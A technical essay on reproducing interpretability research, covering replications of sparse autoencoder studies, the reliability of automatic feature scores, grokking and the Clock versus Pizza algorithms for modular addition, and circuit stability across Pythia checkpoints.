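Had Fletcher and colleagues trained their networks too little to see the benefit? A failed replication is evidence against a claim only to the extent that it would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true effect shows up in 90% of properly trained reruns, that a false one never does, and that a given run has probability *q* of training far enough. Then

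P(failure | claim true) = 1 − 0.9q

If q is 0.95, this is about 0.15, and a failure should make someone who started at even odds 87% sure that the claim is false. If q is 0.3, this is 0.73, and the same person should be only 58% sure.

In the StylEx replication, q was clearly well below 1, since some runs never left the plateau. Because the loss could drop suddenly, a flat loss curve did not show that training had finished. If the team had run AttFind on a stuck model and found nothing, that would have been weak evidence against StylEx.

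How well the replication tests LICO depends on the dataset. The ImageNet run used the published 90 epochs (passes through the data) but only a fifth of the images, so the network received about a fifth as many weight updates. Its baseline accuracy was 49.75%, far below the original 76.13% for ResNet-50. The replication paper lists the network as ResNet-50 in one place and the smaller ResNet-18 in another, but even the original ResNet-18 baseline was 69.76%. Lei and colleagues reported insertion and deletion scores only for ImageNet, so the one direct retest of their saliency results is a single run of a much less accurate network, which provides little evidence about LICO at full scale.

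Undertraining is a poor explanation for the CIFAR-100 results. The team trained with LICO for the published 200 epochs, then for 300 and 500, and got accuracies of 77.0%, 77.0% and 76.3%. Their baseline was about three points below the original, perhaps because they had guessed the network's size or held back 2,500 images for validation.

The OT term is a more plausible cause. With MM alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.6%, compared with 77.7% for the baseline and 77.0% with both terms. A search over loss weights gave the best result with OT switched off. Lei and colleagues had also found that OT alone lowered accuracy slightly, but in their experiments the two terms together did best. The results therefore disagree mainly about the effect of adding OT to MM, and OT is the term whose released code contradicts the paper. Either OT doesn't help, or the version that produced the published results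 differs from both the released code and the paper's description. Fletcher and colleagues conclude only that the paper is not reproducible from the existing resources, which is fair.

### Two teams with the same working code

Complete code removes much but not all of this ambiguity. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) adapted explanation methods to networks that output a representation (a list of numbers) instead of a label. To check whether a method ranks pixels sensibly, they masked the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the representation moved. Masking these pixels should move it further than masking random ones.

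Two student teams from the University of Amsterdam fixed minor bugs in the released code and retrained the networks. Both teams matched the original results on handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings, but their curves for CIFAR-10 differed from the published ones. The original authors replied to both teams and suggested that the weights of the CIFAR-10 network had differed.

The teams disagreed about this result. Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, split the claim into four parts, found that the advantage over random pixels did not reproduce on CIFAR-10, and called the claim partially reproducible. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, treated it as one claim and judged that it held because two of the three ranking methods still beat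 random masking. The disagreement may come partly from how strictly each team worded the claim, but the teams also trained separate networks.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also claimed that training a network to represent separate factors, such as shape and position, in separate units does not make the units' saliency maps more distinct. Both teams agreed. Langezaal and colleagues trained five networks per setting, as in the code, although the paper reported 20. Their correlations were quite different from the published ones, and Crabbé and van der Schaar attributed the difference to the instability of such networks.

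Pariza and colleagues then added a training penalty that smooths the saliency maps, and the maps did become more distinct. They report that the claim did not reproduce under that condition. The original networks had no such penalty, so this result only limits how far the claim generalises.

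## Sparse autoencoders without the original language model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first detailed study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), describes its method carefully and at length, but people who wanted to repeat the study did not have the weights of the language model it examined. The researchers trained that model, a one-layer transformer, on the Pile instead of Anthropic's internal data so that others could repeat the experiments more easily. Outsiders could train a similar model, but the Pythia reruns show that even the same data and starting weights do not produce the same network.

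### The recipe and what it leaves to judgement

The model's MLP block has 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The SAE takes the vector *x* of 512 activations and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of *f*, the list of feature activations, can be exactly zero. The columns of W_d are the feature directions, each of length 1. Training minimises the average over the data of

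‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

The formula sums the squared error over the vector's elements, but the accompanying text defines the error as a mean over them and the penalty as a sum. Implementing the formula literally with a λ chosen for the mean makes the penalty 512 times weaker relative to the error.

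The paper gives most of the other settings. The team trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens, ran it on 40 million passages, kept the activations at 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them. They then trained each SAE for a million steps of 8,192 vectors, just over 8 billion vectors, without repeating any. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the paper concerns one called A/1, with 4,096. Some features stop firing during training, so at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 the team looked for those that had not fired for 12,500 steps and restarted each one from an input that the SAE reconstructed badly.

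The way Bricken and colleagues judged whether a run was good is harder to copy. They looked for a single metric and found none they trusted. An information-based measure, for example, did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They relied on four guides: whether the features made sense on inspection, how often features fired, the reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. Inspection leaves more to the researcher's judgment than any other part of the study. They mention features that made no sense at first and became clear only on a closer look, so a less patient researcher might have rejected the same run. The paper's 14-point rubric for rating features makes the final evaluation easier to repeat but doesn't help much with the many choices before it.

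The evidence for individual features is quite strong. One feature in A/1 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The team trained a second transformer with a different seed and a new SAE on its activations. That SAE contained a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature over about 41 million tokens. The team chose this feature and a few others for close study because they were easy to analyse, so they are not representative of the dictionary.

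### Two substitute models

The Anthropic team invited Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, among others, to comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nanda used gelu-1l, an existing open one-layer model, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). The GitHub user shehper trained a closer substitute for the original model from scratch and published the code in a repository under the original paper's title.

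| | Anthropic's model, dictionary A/1 | gelu-1l | shehper's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Text used to train the model | The Pile, 100 billion tokens | 80% web text and 20% Python code, 22 billion tokens | OpenWebText, about 98 billion tokens |
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Activation vectors used to train the SAE | 8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
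| Features that never fired | 4% | none found | 7% |
| Features that fired extremely rarely | 7% | about 60% | about 5% |

Nanda concluded that the core results seem to replicate. When he replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 92% of the predictive benefit it gets from that block. He examined eight features, excluding very rare ones, and six seemed interpretable. One responded to headlines in title case, another to phrases such as "and I". Six out of eight is compatible with a true share of interpretable features from about 35% to 97%, and Nanda says he did not study this rigorously.

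The biggest mismatch is in the last row of the table. About 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he couldn't interpret them. He suspected the cause was his way of restarting silent features, which gave them new random weights. shehper followed Anthropic's restarting procedure and got about 5%, which fits that suspicion. But shehper also matched the original's dictionary size and number of neurons and used twice as much data as Nanda, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Nanda also reports a bug in his code that failed to keep the feature directions at length 1.

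Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and a second SAE with a different seed learned almost the same direction (cosine 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the transformer. A reader of Nanda's post suggested instead that if these features are on their way to never firing, training pushes all of them towards whatever direction makes them fire least, which would be the same for every seed. Nanda found this fairly persuasive. If this is right, agreement between seeds can come from the training procedure and doesn't necessarily mean that a feature represents anything.

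*Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, by Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic, credits Nanda with noticing how similar the encoder directions are. It also reports that most features in Anthropic's own very wide SAEs had ended up in the same rare cluster. Width may therefore be part of the reason for Nanda's 60%.

shehper's dictionary resembles A/1 more closely. It has features for French, German, Japanese, Hebrew, LaTeX and calendar dates, among many others. The main hidden difference is in the training text. The repository's default batch holds 491,520 tokens, and 200,000 batches make about 98 billion. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion, so training went over the same text roughly eleven times, whereas the Pile is large enough to supply 100 billion tokens without repetition. shehper describes the run as roughly matching Anthropic's number of epochs, but what it matches is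 the number of tokens.

This replication would not be straightforward to repeat either. shehper's main description gives λ as 10⁻³, chosen by a grid search. A separate set of instructions, apparently for another run, gives a value more than 3,000 times smaller, 3 × 10⁻⁷, with a note that this is much smaller than Anthropic's value for unknown reasons. shehper also inspected features only after training, to compare finished models, and lists the effects of switching features off as future work, so the causal part of the original claim was not tested on this model.

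The two replications are decent evidence that SAEs find many interpretable features in small language models, but they don't test the claims about A/1. Measuring the correlation of 0.91 required running both dictionaries on the same tokens, which nobody can do with A/1 without Anthropic's weights. Comparing feature labels is a poor substitute. A/1 and shehper's dictionary both have a feature for Hebrew, but the two features may fire on different tokens. Even within A/1, there are several features for Arabic script, and some of them fire on the definite article, where the main one doesn't.

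### Nine of 180 board states

Othello gives researchers a partial list of the features an SAE ought to find, because the moves played so far determine the state of every square. No such list exists for ordinary text. One researcher trained a small transformer on Othello games, trained an SAE on its activations, and looked for features that track the state of a single square. The SAE had such features for only nine of the 180 possible square states.

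The obvious objection was that the home-trained model was too weak. Li and colleagues had earlier trained a much more accurate Othello model, and its weights were available. One commenter's main reasons for doubt were the quality of the substitute and the possibility that the model's natural features aren't board states at all. The researcher was unsure whether the better model would change the result. A more accurate model might represent the board less ambiguously, which should make its features easier to find. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with the correct answers supplied, had already found the board states in the home-trained model. The probes served as a positive control because they showed that the information was there for an SAE to find.

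Another commenter thought the SAE was undertrained and suggested 10 or 100 times more data. Some evidence supported this, since training for four passes through the data instead of one had noticeably improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The sparsity penalty also had to stay within a narrow range, or training collapsed.

A second team later reported in the same discussion that it had trained SAEs on the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' original model. It tried several dictionary sizes and penalties and found "extremely similar results", so the weak substitute model is unlikely to explain the low count. But the team had not written up its results, and readers can't tell from its short comment how long it trained the SAEs or how it counted a match.

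The remaining explanations concern the SAE and the choice of target. Every square on an Othello board always has a state, so a dictionary of board states would need many active entries for every position, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The model might represent the whole board in a form that a probe can read but that SAE training does little to encourage. In that case, nine out of 180 is a fair result for this kind of SAE but weak evidence about what the model represents.

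### Training length and seed

Even with Anthropic's weights, someone who trained a new SAE should expect to miss many of the original features, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared fewer than half of their features when only the random seed differed. Ghosh and colleagues cite later work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes this less worrying, because the features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs. Two SAEs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it along different axes, so a claim about the subspace is more likely to replicate than a claim about a single feature within it.

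Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments covered four SAE designs and three language models, and the only training setting they varied was the amount of data. More data produced many more strict matches with the reference dictionary but barely changed reconstruction.

Scores on the usual tests of usefulness show no such steady rise. One test measures whether a single feature is enough to detect a given concept, and SAEs trained on little data did about as well as the reference, sometimes better. In another, a language model describes each feature and then tries to predict from the description where the feature will fire. SAEs with smaller training budgets often scored higher on this test. Tests that switch features off to remove a bias or a body of knowledge gave mixed results that depended on the SAE's design. A replicator could not tell from any of these scores that most of the features may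 lack a strict counterpart in the reference dictionary.

The choice of data can improve one score while worsening another. When the team picked activations to be as different from each other as possible, the automatic descriptions scored higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when more data should help. Two dictionaries, one trained on all the data and one on a fixed random fraction, converge to the same features as the data grow, provided that four conditions hold:

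- both runs optimise the same objective;
- the error on each sample approaches the error on the whole population;
- training gets close to the best solution for its sample;
- all the best solutions contain the same features, up to their order.

Paulo and Belrose found that identical data still led to different dictionaries, which suggests that at least one of the last two fails in practice. Either training stops at different imperfect solutions, or several dictionaries are about equally good. In the second case, a replicator can't make up for a missing dictionary by training longer.

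### Partly random dictionaries

How good can a score be when the SAE has found almost nothing real? Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, so the correct dictionary was known. They measured reconstruction as

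explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three found only 3 of 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were far more common than others, which is more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them from the most common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct its inputs well while missing nearly all the rare directions, which matters because many features that interest safety researchers are probably rare.

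The team then turned to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and crippled the SAEs on purpose. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder, which decides when each feature fires, apart from its thresholds. In a softer version each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. The main comparison looks like this:

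| Score | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of an answer and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the scores as matching, which slightly overstates the result for reconstruction, where there is a noticeable gap of six points. The softer version also has more freedom than it may seem to, because a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still acquire a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. So the experiment shows that a dictionary whose directions have to stay close to random vectors can pass the tests replications usually rely on, but it doesn't prove that ordinary SAE features are random. With a few more training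 runs, a replicator could compare the real SAE with the same constrained SAEs and see how much higher it scores.

### Scores that depend on the scorer

Bricken and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in 2023. As a check, they trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights and had Claude 2 describe and score the features. The median score was higher than for A/1, their SAE for the trained transformer. Many features of the randomised model fired on only one token, which makes them trivial to describe. Human ratings with the team's rubric were higher for A/1, partly because the rubric also covers whether a feature has a sensible effect on the next word. A replication that uses only the automatic score would not test for that effect.

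The automatic scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features from SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger open model Apertus-8B while varying four things unrelated to the SAE: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. It then compared their effects with that of the SAE's architecture.

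For every score on both models, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the architecture did. In one test, a language model predicts a feature's activation on each token. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in that test, and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share in any test was 11%, and in that test the text collection accounted for 50%. The gap is wide, although the estimate for architecture must be rough with only three SAEs per model.

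To see whether the same features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

This reliability measure is close to 1 if a feature gets nearly the same score each time, and close to 0 if one feature's scores vary about as much as scores differ between features. Across random draws from the same text, it was −0.02 for the token-prediction test on Pythia-160M and 0.18 for an easier test, in which the language model only has to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Scores were much more consistent when the description was reworded, at 0.86 and 0.82 respectively.

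A stable average score can hide changes in which features score best. On Pythia-160M, the mean score in the easier test stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. Yet for three of the four scores, the ten best features from one random draw of text overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for programming code will rarely activate on Wikipedia, but this doesn't explain differences between two draws from the same collection. If a paper presents its ten most interpretable features and a replicator's top ten look different, the scoring may be the only cause.

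The choice of dictionary also affects the outcome of interventions, such as steering with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs.

Matching a published score therefore does not show that a replicator has recovered the published features. Nanda's 92% does not measure how much his dictionary has in common with A/1. Showing recovery requires comparing the features one by one, using either their directions in the same model or their activations on the same text. Anthropic could have made the second comparison possible without releasing weights, by publishing A/1's activations on a few million tokens of the Pile.

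## Modular addition under other architectures and training lengths

Nanda's substitute for Anthropic's one-layer model differed from it in width, training text and training length, so a mismatch could have had several causes. Small networks that learn arithmetic largely avoid this problem, because a researcher can retrain them with little compute and change one condition at a time. The most popular task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers *a* and *b* and has to return the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a fixed number *p*. Hours on a clock add this way with *p* = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

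In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with *p* = 113 and worked out how it computes the answer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

### Addition by rotation

The network places every number on a circle. It stores *a* as the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/p and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. It then combines the two angles with the identities

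cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

For *p* = 7, the sum 5 + 4 should give 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, two steps around the circle. The table shows the scores for this frequency, for *k* = 2, and for both together.

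| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters more for large *p*. With *p* = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at *k* = 14 but −0.990 at *k* = 35. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

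A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Four more networks trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31. Someone who repeats the study should therefore expect to find the same algorithm, but not necessarily the same frequencies.

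### Where a shorter run would have stopped

Networks trained on this task show grokking, a sudden jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached 100%. To see what happens in between, Nanda and colleagues used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit even for pairs it has memorised. The team divided training into the following phases.

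| Epochs | Phase | Changes in the network | What a replicator who stopped here would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss falls; the key frequencies play no part | Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy and no circuit, so the claim looks false |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, the weights shrink | The same accuracy as before, and a partial circuit that only a targeted test would reveal |
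| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss drops suddenly, the weights shrink sharply | Rapidly improving test accuracy, and a circuit mixed with remnants of memorisation |
| After 14,000 | Stable | Little | The published result |

The second phase is the easiest to misread. At epoch 9,000 the network behaves much as it did at epoch 2,000, although most of the mechanism is already in place. A replicator who saw no change in test accuracy over those 7,000 epochs and gave up would report a failure just before accuracy jumped. Restricted loss would show progress, but computing it requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. A replicator using a different seed wouldn't know them until training finished. The team mentions that one can instead compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest.

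### Why the same number of epochs can be too few

A close copy of the experiment could reuse the published training length of 40,000 epochs but not the published phase boundaries, even with the same settings. All five of the team's seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

The share of pairs in the training set has a much larger effect. With 30–50% of the pairs, the networks grokked, and more data made this happen sooner. With 60% or more, they generalised immediately, without grokking. With 10% or 20%, they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

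Weight decay also affects grokking. It shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions that need only small weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks never grokked, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no circuit formed. The paper states that weaker decay slows grokking, but the figures in its appendix increase with decay, from about 3,000 epochs at 0.3 to 5,000 to 10,000 at 1.0 and 20,000 at 3.0. The first and last figures were probably swapped. If so, a replicator who used a decay of 0.3 and trusted the printed figure would stop training far too early.

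The effect of these settings also depends on *p*. At *p* = 53, the networks never generalised with the standard weight decay of 1, but they did with a decay of 5. At *p* = 401, they generalised immediately at every decay the team tried. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that memorising takes larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while the circuit needs weights of about the same size. Training on the same 30% of pairs means about 840 pairs at *p* = 53, 3,800 at *p* = 113 and 48,000 at *p* = 401.

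Later work supports this picture. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues modelled grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit that differ in efficiency under weight decay. Their model correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. The survey also reports that Liu and colleagues could produce or remove grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. A replicator therefore also needs to know this setting, which researchers can easily leave to a software default. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites several studies that found grokking in networks other than transformers.

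Replicators should therefore report which phase the network reached and how they determined it, since the phase is hard to infer from the epoch count alone.

### A different attention mechanism

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, changed the architecture. They used *p* = 59 and trained on 80% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without delay when trained on that share. Both groups' main networks have one layer, 128 dimensions and four attention heads.

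The rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention can do this because the weight that a head gives to one number can depend on the other. The team replaced each attention matrix *M* with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where *J* is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 this is ordinary attention. At α = 0 the heads give every position the same weight, so they can only add the two numbers' vectors together.

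Networks with α = 0 still reached 100% accuracy, but with an algorithm that the team named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, though some fall on opposite sides of it. The network can ignore the side by taking absolute values, which its ReLU units compute easily, and then use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to recover the full angle. The two algorithms give these scores:

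Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza's weakness is the extra factor, which in the example with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1 is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, even though both sums have the same answer. The numbers 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the right line is hard to identify. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

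Accuracy can't distinguish the two algorithms, so Zhong and colleagues devised two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the vectors for *a* and *b*. It should be near 1 for the Pizza, which treats the two vectors alike. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by the standard deviation of those logits over all pairs. A low value means the logits depend strongly on *a* − *b*, as the extra factor implies.

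| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main directions of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A replicator who tested only the published Clock formula might well mistake that 75% for a partial success.

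The learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock at intermediate values of α, and the switch came at a higher α in wider networks. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, the team obtained a Pizza after several tries. A replicator could therefore get the other algorithm by changing only the width. Training length also matters. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared. Someone who stopped that run early might have blamed the architecture for a difference that more training would have removed.

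These results cover a minority of the trained networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer runs, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the team's strict criterion for a circle. The others learned lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had reported that every generalising network they trained with weight decay used some version of the rotation algorithm. The two groups used different settings and criteria, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

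### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from a largely overlapping team dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use an approximation in which each neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for its frequency. One group contains many candidates, but combining groups from a few frequencies singles out the answer. The team found that the number of frequencies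 grew roughly with the logarithm of *p*, as their theory predicts, in both transformers and simpler networks without attention.

Under this paper's account, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the same general plan. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the networks use the same algorithm and have equivalent internal geometry. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that results from adding two points on a circle. A true Clock would have produced only the circle's edge, so the network that had served as the example of a Clock looked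 like a Pizza at this stage of the computation.

They also prove when this should happen. Suppose that each neuron in a group receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts particular to that neuron. If φ and ψ are always equal, the group's inputs form the disc. If they vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions. The torus appeared in networks that receive the vectors for *a* and *b* side by side instead of added together. A pure Clock can't arise under these assumptions.

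It is still unclear how much of Zhong and colleagues' distinction this removes. The disc describes the inputs to the MLP neurons, while gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance describe the outputs of the whole network. Two networks can therefore share the disc but process it differently in later steps. Values of 0.33 and 0.99 are too far apart to ignore, so the architecture clearly affects something measurable. Whether that counts as a second algorithm depends on how detailed the definition of "algorithm" is, and a replicator has to decide this before checking whether a mechanism carried over. The reanalysis was easy to start because the disputed weights were public.

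### Rival explanations of similar networks

A disagreement about group operations arose without any such change in architecture. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, in which every element has an inverse. Addition modulo *p* is one example. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn to solve all such tasks with a generalised form of the rotation algorithm. This algorithm uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b* and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice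 the earlier score.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on rearrangements under what McCracken and colleagues describe as identical conditions, but reached a different explanation. They found circuits based on cosets, which are subsets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to place 2". Cosets can narrow down the answer. For example, if *b* moves the first object to place 4 and *a* moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, then doing *b* and then *a* must move the first object to place 2. This cuts the possible answers from 120 to 24, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one.

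The earlier evidence looked strong, but it can't separate the two explanations. In one of Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ networks, removing the key representations from the logits raised the loss from nearly zero to about 21, and keeping only those representations lowered it below its original value. However, a function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a constant plus a part that belongs to the "standard" representation. That representation was among the key ones in this network, so removing it would destroy either mechanism. The formula also appeared incomplete, since it explained 95–98% of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but only 59% for this S₅ network and between 46% and 68% for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon.

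Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They describe a circuit built on a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For S₅, an example is five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular figure in four dimensions. Each element of S₅ permutes the corners, and all the elements that send one given corner to another form a coset. The same structure can therefore be described with matrices or with cosets, so each earlier team could have been partly right.

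Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test called a compact proof. The researcher uses the explanation to prove, with less computation than trying every input, that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If the explanation omits something important, the proof will give only a weak guarantee. Progress on this dispute required a test that the rival explanations would not both pass. More retraining could not have settled it, since both sides could produce as many networks as they liked.

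### Language models over training and scale

The long delay in grokking depends on repeated training on a small dataset. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, though they still dropped suddenly. The delay returned when the network was trained on only 700 examples. Language models are trained on far more varied text, so a replicator should expect mechanisms to appear abruptly, but not necessarily long after the model has memorised its data.

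In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the "Mary and John" task, and at each checkpoint looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

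The circuit for "Mary and John" works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second set passes this on to a third, which uses it to copy "Mary". Other heads lower the score of "John" in the last step, but they do not use the second set's output. The heads that copy the name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size, during or just before the model learned the task. Someone who trained a copy of any of these models on one billion tokens would probably not find these heads.

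Individual heads did not keep their roles throughout training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, without a lasting fall in performance. Towards the end of training, a head in layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as days of the week, just as a head in layer 11 took over. Two researchers using different checkpoints from the same run could therefore correctly attribute the same task to different heads.

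To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, the team disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have influenced the same point. The responsible heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. This share did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles, and it was similar in all four models from 160 million parameters upwards. One smaller difference was that Pythia-160M lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect the repetition. Another was that heads that lower the score of repeated words helped with the task in Pythia but made performance worse in GPT-2 Small.

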